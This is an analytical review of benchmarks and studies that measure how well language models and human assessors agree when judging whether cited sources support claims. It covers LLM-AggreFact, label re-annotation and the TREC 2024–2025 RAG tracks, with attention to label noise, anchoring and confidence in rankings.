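GauntletScore, a commercial system, scored 79.51. It splits a claim into parts, checks them with up to three models from different providers, and counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells it, and they have not disclosed its code or which three models it uses. But they froze the system before testing, ran the test set once and released all 29,320 predictions, so anyone can recompute the score. Their 95% confidence interval, 78.5 to 80.5, includes the scores of all five leading decision models.

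Differences this small are weak evidence that one checker is better than another. The leaderboard averages the eleven datasets without weighting them, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth. Missing one of the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN lowers a checker's overall average by 0.08 points. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, so one more such miss would have put it second. Without AggreFact-CNN, nimble-v4-max would lead by about 0.8 points. Checkers with nearly equal averages can also make quite different mistakes.

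The differences between datasets are much larger. Every leading system scores close to 90 on REVEAL and close to 60 on ExpertQA. GauntletScore accepted 60.5% of ExpertQA's supported claims and rejected 59.5% of its unsupported ones, which is only a little better than chance. Either these claims are unusually difficult or the labels follow a different standard from the one the checkers apply. There is some reason to suspect the labels, because an expert who knows that calcium carbonate is an alkali will accept a citation that doesn't say so, while a checker told to use only the passage will reject it.

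### Eight judges of deep-research citations

LLM-AggreFact gives the checker a document and a single claim, whereas deep-research systems search the web at length and write reports that link to live pages. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as checkers of such citations. They used one long report covering 25 topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins, and planted errors in about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or linking to a page on the wrong subject.

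The report yielded 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Each model classified whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts in it. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a *finite* sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but defines the series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim.

On factual support, F1 for the "supported" label ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest model, to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 49 times as much. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. All eight confidence intervals overlap, and Leung and colleagues conclude that the models are statistically indistinguishable. The data don't quite justify that conclusion. Because the models judged the same pairs, the natural test is to compare them pair by pair, as Hobbs and Hinson did with their system, and this can detect a difference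 even when the separate intervals overlap. It is safer to conclude that this benchmark has not established a difference between the cheapest and the most expensive judge.

The models made different kinds of error, although their F1 scores were similar (0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini). Under the gold labels, only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, are supported. The published rates imply that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 of these and wrongly accepted about 12 of the other 509. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected only about 21 but wrongly accepted about 71. Leung and colleagues describe the rejection of good citations as the main problem on factual support, but most of GPT-5.4-mini's errors were acceptances of bad citations, which would matter to someone who wants to catch them.

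The labels began as the verdicts of other language models. A council of six models judged every pair on both questions, giving 1,248 decisions, and was unanimous on 870. One human reviewer checked these, correcting any errors they noticed, and then decided the remaining 378, of which 263 concerned relevance and 115 factual support. Leung and colleagues report no second reviewer and no measure of agreement between people.

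A person therefore looked at every label, but for most labels the reviewer started from a verdict that six models had agreed on, and may have missed some mistakes while working through 870 of them. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because models tend to make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of a related grading task, three language models judged 84 items on which Jev had been confident but, according to the reference labels, wrong. They gave Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. If the reference labels are right, a council of these models would have agreed on the wrong answer nearly every time, though some of the labels may be mistaken.

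Two of the eight models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also on the council. When the council was unanimous and the reviewer didn't change the decision, their own earlier verdict became the gold label. These two models have the highest scores, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Opus on factual support. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap doesn't drive their findings, and point to the disputed decisions as a fairer comparison. On those decisions, GPT-5-mini still scores highest on relevance, but Opus's F1 on factual support falls from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini's rises to 0.78, the highest score. The overlap may therefore have helped Opus, although a ranking based on 115 decisions is uncertain.

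In the disputed cases, individual council members matched the reviewer's final label on factual support only 43 to 67% of the time. That is about what guessing would produce, so these cases needed a human verdict. A second person might have decided many of them differently, but there is no second set of labels to check this against.

The relevance question was also badly separated from the factual one. One criterion in the prompt was whether the page provides "supporting information for the claims", so a page on the right topic that contradicts the claim could reasonably pass or fail on relevance. The gold labels pass 79.3% of pairs on relevance, while the eight models pass between 42.9% and 72.0%. Some of what the benchmark counts as strictness may be models following the wording of the prompt.

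Editing also does not explain all the unsupported pairs. About 40% of the claims kept their original wording and source, yet only 18.4% of pairs count as supported. If claims correspond roughly to pairs, more than half of the unedited claims also failed. The original citations may have been poor, or the council may have applied a very strict standard that the reviewer accepted. The benchmark is therefore best read as a test of how closely eight models follow a standard that similar models set and one person corrected. It gives useful evidence that price is a poor guide to quality, but weaker evidence of how often any of the eight models would agree with careful readers.

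### A human audit of legal citations

In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge citations in machine-written Chinese legal research reports, and asked a legal expert to label samples of the same citations using the report's text, the claim and the source. The judgment has three parts. *Existence* means that the cited law or case can be found. *Fidelity* means that the report describes it accurately, including its conditions and exceptions. *Applicability*, the part closest to citation support as defined here, means that the law or case supports the particular claim for which the report cites it.

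A second expert labelled the citations of laws independently, and Li and colleagues also ran the model twice. This allows three comparisons on identical items:

| Who is compared | Fidelity, 137 laws | Applicability, 204 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Model and main expert | 87.6%, κ 0.84 | 86.3%, κ 0.80 |
| Main expert and second expert | 79.6%, κ 0.73 | 88.2%, κ 0.83 |
| Model, first and second run | 89.8%, κ 0.86 | 89.7%, κ 0.85 |

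The model matched the main expert on 11 more items than the second expert did for fidelity, but on four fewer for applicability. When rerun on the same material, the model gave a different label on about one item in ten, so some of its disagreement with the main expert is probably due to chance.

The fidelity result is less impressive than it looks, because the model had in effect received more guidance on the main expert's standard than the second expert had. The main expert led most of the work on the annotation rules, while the second expert was less involved. The team also adjusted the prompts, model settings and decision rules on a pilot set before the audit. Li and colleagues describe the result as agreement with their protocol, which they distinguish from "objective legal truth".

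Agreement also depends on how the labels are scored. "Consistent" and "minor omission" are separate fidelity labels, but both earn full marks. When Li and colleagues compare marks instead of labels, agreement between the model and the main expert on applicability rises from 86.3% to 94.6%, so most of their disagreements on applicability didn't affect the mark. That is good for a scoring system, but the lower figure is more useful to a reader who needs to know whether a qualification is missing.

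Existence needs to be treated separately because checking it mostly means looking things up. The two experts agreed on existence for all 257 laws, so averages that combine it with the other two parts overstate how often people agree on the harder questions. For court cases, the automatic check matched the expert on existence in only 86.9% of 107 items, even though this is supposedly the most mechanical part. A citation missing from the databases counts as unresolved, even if the case exists.

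### What happens when people check the labels again

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined the labels that checkers are scored against. They collected 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. About half were labelled supported. A language model had first removed statements too vague to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to. The team also dropped statements copied almost word for word from the source.

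Reading every remaining item would have taken too long, so they looked for labels that seemed doubtful:

1. Four language models judged each item and explained their verdicts. On about 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. Another model assessed whether each dissenting explanation was complete, coherent and faithful to the evidence. The item went forward only if the explanation passed all three tests, which left 344 items.
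3. Two of five researchers read each of these, together with the model's explanation, and recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.
4. The team reviewed 171 items on which the two readers had differed, to separate slips from real disagreement.

They concluded that 117 of the 344 items had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the whole collection and ambiguous items 9.1%. The two readers had initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 items. These were by design the hardest cases, but such low agreement means that the corrected labels also involve a fair amount of judgment.

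The largest group of ambiguous items, 38%, lacked context. Another 30% had wording with more than one reasonable meaning, and 20% required outside knowledge, such as a football item whose verdict depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same club. Most of the rest concerned rounding. People disagree over much the same things when they label citations from scratch.

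The errors were unevenly spread, and most corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. Among the collection's AggreFact-CNN items, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the review, and the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62, so the researchers must have reversed about a third of the original "unsupported" labels. Across all 14 datasets, unsupported items fell from 869 to 693, while supported items rose slightly, from 872 to 897.

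This affects the LLM-AggreFact rankings. GauntletScore ranks first because of its result on AggreFact-CNN, where it rejected 33 of the 57 claims labelled unsupported, while one of its component models used alone rejected 21. If a third of those 57 labels are also wrong, a checker can gain points by rejecting claims that the article does support. Hobbs and Hinson describe many of the extra claims GauntletScore rejected as real errors, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity, but AI agents read those examples and no person checked them. GauntletScore may really be better on this dataset, but the labels are too few and too doubtful to show by how much.

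Seo and colleagues then scored nine checkers with the original labels, and again after correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items. The figures below are macro F1, with ranks in brackets. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the changes matters more now than the scores.

| Checker | Original labels | After the review | Ambiguous items, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
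| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

After the review of the labels, every score rose by 8 to 13 points, but MiniCheck-7B, the only model built for the task, fell from second place to fifth. A developer using the original labels might have chosen it over o1, which was four points ahead of it after the review.

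Some of this change follows from how the team corrected the labels. They changed a label only when a language model's answer differed from it, and always to that model's answer. Other language models are likely to give the same answer, so their scores would rise even if some corrections were mistaken. Seo and colleagues reduced this effect by leaving the four models used to find the disputed items out of the ranking, but o1 and the other general models still resemble those four more than MiniCheck does. MiniCheck's fall in the ranking may therefore be partly due to the use of general language models to select the items.

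Selection also explains the very low scores on the ambiguous items. Guessing would give a macro F1 of roughly 50 on balanced items, but o1 scored 9.4, which means it contradicted nearly every label. Seo and colleagues had picked these items because models contradicted the labels, so low scores were to be expected, and they don't show that o1 is worse than a small model at judging unclear cases. The team suspects that datasets label such cases in different ways, which is plausible but wouldn't alone explain a score so far below guessing.

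These items show how easily the standard for accepting a statement can change. The checker o1 accepted 84% of the statements that depended on outside knowledge when its prompt had no examples, but 53% when it had nine worked examples. Two strong checkers, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clean items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

The total of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the researchers read a persuasive explanation for one verdict before deciding, which could have swayed them. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a re-annotation of two formal logic datasets, avoided part of this risk by hiding the outputs of the models under test from its annotators. The total may be too low because nobody reviewed the items on which all four models agreed with the label, so any wrong labels among them were missed. Roughly 350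 other items, on which at least one model disagreed with the label, failed the test of the explanation and also kept their original labels without human review.

The figure also doesn't apply to the full datasets, as Seo and colleagues point out. The first filter alone discarded about 42% of statements as too vague. In a separate sample of 100 ExpertQA statements, it discarded 63. On the ExpertQA items that survived both the filter and the review, o1 had a macro F1 of 84 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 83. Today's best systems score far lower on the full dataset, at 60. The two measures differ, and the researchers had also balanced the classes and corrected the labels. Still, the contrast suggests that vague statements and doubtful labels account for much of ExpertQA's difficulty. A checker in everyday use will also be given vague statements, so removing them makes the benchmark cleaner but less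 realistic.

### How label errors limit the score

A checker that is always right will disagree with every wrong label. If 7% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 93%, and an improvement beyond that point can't come from better judgment. For a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, measured accuracy on a two-level scale is

measured = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the checker's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. The second term covers items where the checker and the label are both wrong and therefore match. With a = 0.90 and e = 0.07, measured accuracy is 0.844. The label errors have cost nearly six points.

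Balanced accuracy can drop far more when unsupported citations are rare. If 900 of 1,000 citations are supported and annotators mislabel 5% of each group, they will label 45 supported citations as unsupported and 5 unsupported ones as supported. The "unsupported" class will then have 140 items, of which only 95 belong there. A perfect checker flags only those 95, so it scores 68% on that class. It accepts 855 of the 860 items labelled supported, or 99.4%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 84%, although 95% of the labels are right.

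*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) describes the same effect in medical testing. When only 10% of patients had a disease, errors in the reference labels distorted the measured share of sick patients a model detected much more than the measured share of healthy patients it cleared. Labeling healthy patients as sick caused the worst distortions. The equivalent in citation checking is an annotator rejecting a good citation, the error Seo and colleagues found most often.

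It is tempting to conclude that a checker near the limit has only label errors left to explain. That doesn't follow, because a checker can also match wrong labels. Suppose 100 labels out of 1,000 are wrong:

| | Matches among 900 right labels | Matches among 100 wrong labels | Measured accuracy | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Imperfect checker | 830 | 60 | 89% | 130 |

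The imperfect checker is one point below the limit. Of its 110 measured errors, 70 are real mistakes. The benchmark counts another 60 mistakes as successes because the labels are wrong too. If the checker matched a few more wrong labels, it could exceed the supposed limit while still making over 100 mistakes.

Checkers can reproduce wrong labels for several reasons. A model trained on data from the same annotators may learn their habits. A weak checker may rely on matching words, as careless annotators do. The LLM-AggreFact test labels are also public, and Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge they can't rule out that models were trained on them.

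Comparing the errors with a second set of labels gives a better idea of their cause. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) did this for a small model called Laya on a different classification task. An independent labeller disagreed with the gold label on 37 items. Laya was wrong on 40% of those and on 12% of the rest, but the disputed items accounted for only about 15 of its 140 errors on average. Counting a match with either label as correct would raise its accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, the estimated accuracy of the labels was 97.1% and the best model reached 86.1%, so label errors explained little of the model's errors there either.

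These tasks differ greatly from citation checking, where ambiguous items are probably more common. In Seo and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 24 points short of a perfect score with the original labels and 14 points short after the labels were reviewed and cleaned. Some of the remaining gap may reflect wrong labels that the review missed, but it can't all be dismissed as label errors without reading the items.

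Nobody has measured the limit for the full LLM-AggreFact test set. The leading systems' close scores don't show that they have reached it, because similar systems can have similar weaknesses, which would make their scores cluster well below the limit. On AggreFact-CNN, for example, six leading systems score between 63.9 and 67.8, but the small model from *FactCG*, published in 2025, had already reached 70.1, and GauntletScore reached 76.5.

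The 68 items on which Seo and colleagues sided with the label give some idea of those weaknesses. The model had missed a fine detail of the statement in 47% of them and misread the evidence in 37%. Missed details were also the main cause of error in *AttributionBench* a year earlier. All 68 of the model's explanations had passed another model's tests for completeness, coherence and faithfulness before a person found the mistake.

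## What happened when trained assessors and a language model judged the same citations?

At TREC 2024, GPT-4o and trained human assessors independently gave the same three-level label to 56% of citations. For another group of citations, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and they gave the same label 72% of the time. Even with 56% agreement, GPT-4o's labels and the assessors' labels ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order.

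In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation, research teams run their systems on the same questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises it and supplies the assessors. A 2024 track covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and writes an answer from them. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used the track's results to test whether a language model could do the assessors' work.

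### How the study worked

The questions, called topics, came from Bing search logs and needed long answers. One was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Each system split its answer into sentences and listed the passages it cited for each. The study covers 45 submissions, or runs, on 36 topics.

For each citation, the assessor read the sentence and the passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o received the same sentence and passage with a prompt based on the "according to" test. Thakur and colleagues compared the two under two conditions:

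- *From scratch*: the assessor saw only the sentence and the passage. This produced 6,742 verdicts on 22 topics.
- *Post-editing*: the assessor also saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. This produced 4,165 verdicts on the other 14 topics.

A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget allowed the assessors to judge only the first. A sentence that stated two facts, each supported by a different cited passage, could therefore get "partial support" at best. The same rule applied to the assessors and the model, so it doesn't favour either, but it probably increased the number of partial cases, which are the hardest to agree on.

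GPT-4o had less context than the assessors. It saw one sentence and one passage at a time, while each assessor worked through a whole topic and read many answers to the same question. For example, an assessor who reached the sentence "This relationship inspired her song 'Dear John'" would probably know by then that the relationship was with John Mayer, but GPT-4o had to infer it from the passage. In another TREC track that year, the organisers addressed this problem by letting assessors open the full report whenever a sentence was unclear on its own (*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*, 2025). Nobody has measured how much the missing context affected GPT-4o's verdicts.

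### Where the verdicts differed

The table gives the from-scratch results as percentages of all 6,742 citations.

| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: no support | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

The assessors and the model agreed on 56.0% of citations, the sum of the diagonal. Thakur and colleagues don't report a kappa for these verdicts, but it can be calculated from the totals. Two raters with these label frequencies would agree on 33.9% of citations by chance, so kappa is (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339), or about 0.33.

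Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Only 7.4% of citations got "full" from one judge and "none" from the other. Reducing the scale to two levels raises agreement to 74% (kappa 0.47) if partial support counts as a failure and 75% (kappa 0.37) if it counts as a success, again calculated from the table.

GPT-4o gave the higher label in 70% of the conflicts (30.8 of 44.0 percentage points). This imbalance suggests different standards more than random mistakes.

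The disagreement matters most for bad citations. Of the citations in which the assessor found no support, GPT-4o agreed on only 39%, rating 44% as partial support and 17% as full support. When GPT-4o found full support, the assessor disagreed about a third of the time and found no support 13% of the time.

Someone using GPT-4o to find bad citations could catch more of them by treating "partial" as a warning too. This would flag 83% of the citations that the assessor rejected, but also about 25% of those that the assessor considered fully supported. It would still miss the other 17% of rejected citations, which GPT-4o rated as fully supported. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on the threshold for flagging a citation, which a user can adjust.

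The most common disagreement, on 15.1% of citations, was that GPT-4o found partial support where the assessor found none. The written definitions don't explain this. The track defined a passage as giving "no support" if it is "completely irrelevant" and supports no part of the sentence, while GPT-4o's prompt required only the second condition. The track's stricter definition should have led assessors to use the label less often than GPT-4o, but they used it nearly twice as often.

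One of these citations was for a sentence saying that Swift became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices" as she matured. The cited passage quotes someone saying that after a breakup "now she's way less naive". The assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o's label fits the literal definitions better, because the passage does back the words "less naive". The assessor may have thought that a remark about one breakup says little about how she matured. In other cases, GPT-4o gave partial credit to a passage that shared the sentence's theme but supported nothing in it. Thakur and colleagues count this as one of its typical errors.

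### Why the rankings still agreed

TREC's organisers mainly need to know which systems are better. They gave each citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *Weighted precision* is the average score over the sentences that have a citation, and *weighted recall* is the average score over all sentences, counting those without a citation as 0. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one without a citation has a weighted precision of 0.75 and a weighted recall of 0.5.

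Thakur and colleagues compared the two rankings of runs using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the assessors judged from scratch, tau for weighted precision was 0.88. If there were no ties, this means the assessors and GPT-4o put about 94% of pairs of runs in the same order.

A ranking can survive a lot of disagreement over single citations, for three reasons.

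First, a bias that affects every run raises all the scores without changing their order. The average citation earned 0.53 points from the assessors and 0.64 from GPT-4o (calculated from the table above). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, lists each run's scores, and GPT-4o gave every run a higher precision than the assessors did when they judged from scratch.

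Second, errors partly cancel out in an average. Each run had about 150 judged citations, so a harsh verdict on one will often offset an over-generous verdict on another. With fewer citations, errors cancel out less. Tau was 0.60 when the comparison was made topic by topic, but 0.47 over all combinations of a topic and a run, where each score rests on about seven citations.

Third, the runs varied widely in quality, with precision scores from the assessors ranging from 0.79 to below 0.2. Even a rough judge can tell such systems apart. Among the 22 runs that the assessors scored highest, tau calculated from the published scores is about 0.78.

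Even when tau is high, the scores themselves can also be unreliable. The assessors gave two of the weaker runs similar precision scores, 0.25 and 0.27, but GPT-4o gave the first 0.25 and the second 0.45. The assessors scored one version of a team's system at 0.64 and another at 0.57, while GPT-4o gave both 0.74, so a developer who relied on GPT-4o would have missed the difference.

The difference between rank correlation and agreement on single citations is clearest in the two conditions. All figures below were calculated from the published tables, except the matching labels and the taus.

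| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Agreement on "no support" | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on "partial support" | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Agreement on "full support" | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Conflicts in which GPT-4o was more generous | 70% | 72% |
| Assessor's rejections that GPT-4o also rejected | 39% | 52% |
| Kendall's tau between runs, weighted precision | 0.88 | 0.79 |

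With post-editing, the judges agreed on many more citations, but their rankings of the runs agreed less, probably because an average over 14 topics is noisier than one over 22. A tau of 0.88 means that a TREC organiser can use GPT-4o in place of assessors to rank very different systems, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to believe GPT-4o's verdict on a particular citation.

### A third judge for the conflicts

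When a checker and a person disagree, either could be wrong. Thakur and colleagues therefore randomly sampled about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had an independent human judge label them from scratch. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, also labelled them, using the same prompt GPT-4o had received.

| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge matched the assessor | 31%, κ −0.03 | 37%, κ 0.07 |
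| Independent judge matched GPT-4o | 51%, κ 0.29 | 52%, κ 0.27 |
| Independent judge matched neither (calculated) | 18% | 11% |
| Llama and the assessor | κ −0.20 | κ −0.06 |
| Llama and GPT-4o | κ 0.60 | κ 0.46 |

The independent judge agreed with GPT-4o considerably more often than with the assessor. Thakur and colleagues take this to mean that language models "can be a reliable alternative" for this work. The result does show that assessors' labels are an unreliable gold standard. Some of the assessors' errors were simple mistakes. One passage says that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 and that the romance was "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor found no support in it for a sentence saying exactly that. In another case, the assessor labeled a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the quoted text of the passage never mentions him. Thakur and colleagues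 suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew.

The result is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge because one person made all the decisions, and that person was lenient, choosing "full support" for 50% of the conflicts. The assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of them, and both language models had chosen "partial support" for about half. GPT-4o gave the higher label in 70% of the from-scratch conflicts, so a judge who always picked the higher label would agree with it 70% of the time without reading the citations. The study doesn't report how often the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o when GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, which is needed to separate good judgment from leniency.

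Some of the rulings against GPT-4o are also debatable. One sentence says that Swift, at 20, dated 17-year-old Taylor Lautner, and that the age gap made the relationship controversial. The cited passage gives both ages and calls the relationship "possibly illegal in many states". Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's label of "partial support" as a mistake, but a strict reader could defend it because the passage never says that anyone objected at the time.

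Llama's verdicts add little. It sided strongly with GPT-4o, but it had the same prompt and, like GPT-4o, often chose the middle label.

### What a sample of conflicts can't show

The sample contained only items on which the assessor and GPT-4o had already disagreed, so the very low kappas between the independent judge and the assessors (−0.03 and 0.07) do not measure human-human agreement.

An invented example shows how strong this effect is. Three equally careful people, Ann, Ben and Cara, label 100 citations as supported or unsupported. They are unanimous on 70, and each is the odd one out on 10 of the rest, so any two of them agree on 80. On the 20 citations where Ann and Ben disagree, Cara sides with each of them 10 times. Her agreement with each falls from 80% to 50%, and her kappa will be about zero if the two labels are equally common. The drop occurs only because the selection removed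 every citation on which Ann and Ben agreed, including the 70 on which Cara agreed with both.

The same limit applies to the TREC sample. The assessor and GPT-4o gave different labels to every item, so the independent judge could match at most one of them each time, and the two match rates could not add up to more than 100%. The sample can show which of the two the judge matched more often when they disagreed, but not how often the judge would agree with either on citations in general.

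To find that out, the judge would also have had to label some of the 56% of citations on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. It is natural to assume that the judge would have confirmed nearly all of them, but nobody checked. The overall figures depend heavily on that share. If *c* is the share that the judge would have confirmed, then

agreement with the assessor = 0.56*c* + 0.44 × 0.31

agreement with GPT-4o = 0.56*c* + 0.44 × 0.51

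| Agreed items the judge would have confirmed | Agreement with the assessor | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 64% | 73% |
| 76% | 56% | 65% |

These figures are hypothetical, and they are approximate because the sample gave every topic the same weight, regardless of how many conflicts it had. The study established the gap of about 9 points in GPT-4o's favour, which is the same in every row because it comes entirely from the conflicts. The study left open the level of agreement between the two people, which ranges from 56% to 70% in this table and could be lower still.

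The study doesn't show whether GPT-4o matched the assessor more or less often than a second person would have, even though it collected nearly 11,000 human verdicts. GPT-4o matched the assessor on 56% of citations. If the independent judge would have confirmed 90% of the assessor's verdicts on those citations, a second person would have matched the assessor on 64% of all citations, more often than GPT-4o did. If the judge would have confirmed fewer than about 76%, GPT-4o would have matched the assessor more often than a second person. A few hundred more human verdicts on citations where the assessor and GPT-4o agreed would have answered the question.

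Studies that send only disagreements to a further judge often have this problem. Reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to find wrong labels, because most wrong labels are likely to be among them. But it can't provide a baseline for human agreement unless the judge also sees a random sample of the agreed items, preferably without knowing which items are which.

### Does post-editing improve verdicts or just make them agree?

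Post-editing raised the share of matching labels from 56% to 72%. One explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. An assessor torn between "partial" and "none" may settle on "partial" because GPT-4o chose it. Keeping the label also takes less effort than justifying a change, and the assessors had thousands of citations to judge.

The pattern of changes fits this explanation. When GPT-4o's label was "partial", assessors agreed with it 33% of the time when judging from scratch and 59% when post-editing, with the label in view. Agreement rose from 66% to 76% for "full" and from 76% to 84% for "none" (all calculated from the two matrices). The label appeared to have the most effect on "partial" judgments, where the scale is vaguest and people are least sure. The most serious conflicts, in which GPT-4o's label was "full" and the assessor's was "none",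 didn't become rarer, making up 5.9% of citations from scratch and 6.3% with post-editing. Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors tended to accept GPT-4o's label unless it was clearly a mistake.

A second explanation for the higher agreement is that the label made the assessors more accurate. Many of their errors came from overlooking a sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. Seeing "full support" next to a passage that seems irrelevant could prompt an assessor to reread it and find the sentence they missed. Anchoring and rereading may both have occurred, and their effects can't be separated using the match rate alone.

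A third possibility is that the 14 post-editing topics were easier. No citation appeared in both conditions, so the study can't rule this out. GPT-4o's labels offer a rough check, because it worked in the same way under both conditions. It labelled 46% of citations "full", 36% "partial" and 18% "none" in the first set, and 49%, 32% and 19% in the second. The mix of labels was fairly similar, which makes it less likely that the topics explain the whole 16-point rise. They could still explain some of it, because sets with the same mix of labels can differ in how clear-cut the cases are.

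In the conflicts that remained after post-editing, the independent third judge sided with GPT-4o on 52% and with the assessor on only 37%. One would expect the opposite, because an assessor who overrules a visible label presumably has a good reason. Either the assessors often overruled GPT-4o without good reason, or the judge was too lenient to recognise their reasons. In both cases, it seems unsafe to assume that a person who can see the checker's verdict will reliably correct its errors.

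A better experiment would randomly divide the same citations between assessors who see the label and assessors who don't, and would include some deliberately wrong labels. If assessors accept many of the wrong labels, they are anchoring. If they correct those labels and also make fewer mistakes elsewhere, post-editing helps.

Until someone runs such a test, the 72% should not count as agreement between checkers and people in the usual sense, because the human verdict was not independent. The same caution applies to human labels that began as models' suggestions, like those in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues.

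### The 2025 evaluations

TREC repeated the exercise in 2025 with a newer model than GPT-4o. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compare NIST assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions were longer, at several sentences each, but the three levels and the rule of judging only the first citation stayed the same. The comparison covers 17 questions and more than 50 runs.

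GPT-OSS 120B and the assessors again agreed well on the ranking of runs, and Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable surrogate for ranking runs. Like GPT-4o, it was more generous than the assessors, scoring nearly every run higher. The difference varied enough between runs to reverse some comparisons by a wide margin. For example, the assessors gave one run a weighted precision of 0.57 and another 0.49, while GPT-OSS 120B gave them 0.63 and 0.80.

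The overview doesn't report agreement on individual support verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the newer model improved on GPT-4o's 56%. Its agreement figures of 0.30 to 0.34 come from a separate task on *relevance*, in which automatic judges scored passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of a question each passage covered. These figures are the shares of exact matches for the best entries, and the highest kappa among those entries was 0.21. Relevance and citation support are different judgments, so low agreement on relevance is weak evidence about agreement on support.

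A second 2025 track, RAGTIME, also collected verdicts on citations. Systems wrote English reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, and NIST assigned each cited document to an assessor who could read its language. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the track needed 25,032 verdicts, but assessors gave only 17,071 because of an error in assigning the work. GPT-5 Mini supplied the other 7,961, almost a third of the total.

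To see whether this was acceptable, the organisers ran GPT-5 Mini on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that assessors had already judged. Its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. If half of the sample was fully supported, the model and the assessors agreed on about 81% of the yes/no verdicts. Lawrie and colleagues say this is similar to the agreement they found when they checked a small sample of the assessors' verdicts themselves. This hints that the model may have agreed with the assessors about as well as other people did. But they don't report the size of their sample or the level of agreement they found, and they say the reliability of the labels needs more investigation.

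Anyone who later tests a checker against the RAGTIME labels will need to separate the assessors' labels from the one-third that GPT-5 Mini filled in. A high score on GPT-5 Mini's labels would show only that the checker agrees with that model.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared resource that could eventually supply better comparisons. It tests automatic judges on answers submitted to several TREC tracks. Developers submit a judge as a program or upload its verdicts, and the organisers keep the human labels secret, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training. The resource measures agreement on both individual labels and rankings, so it can show both sides of the contrast found in 2024.

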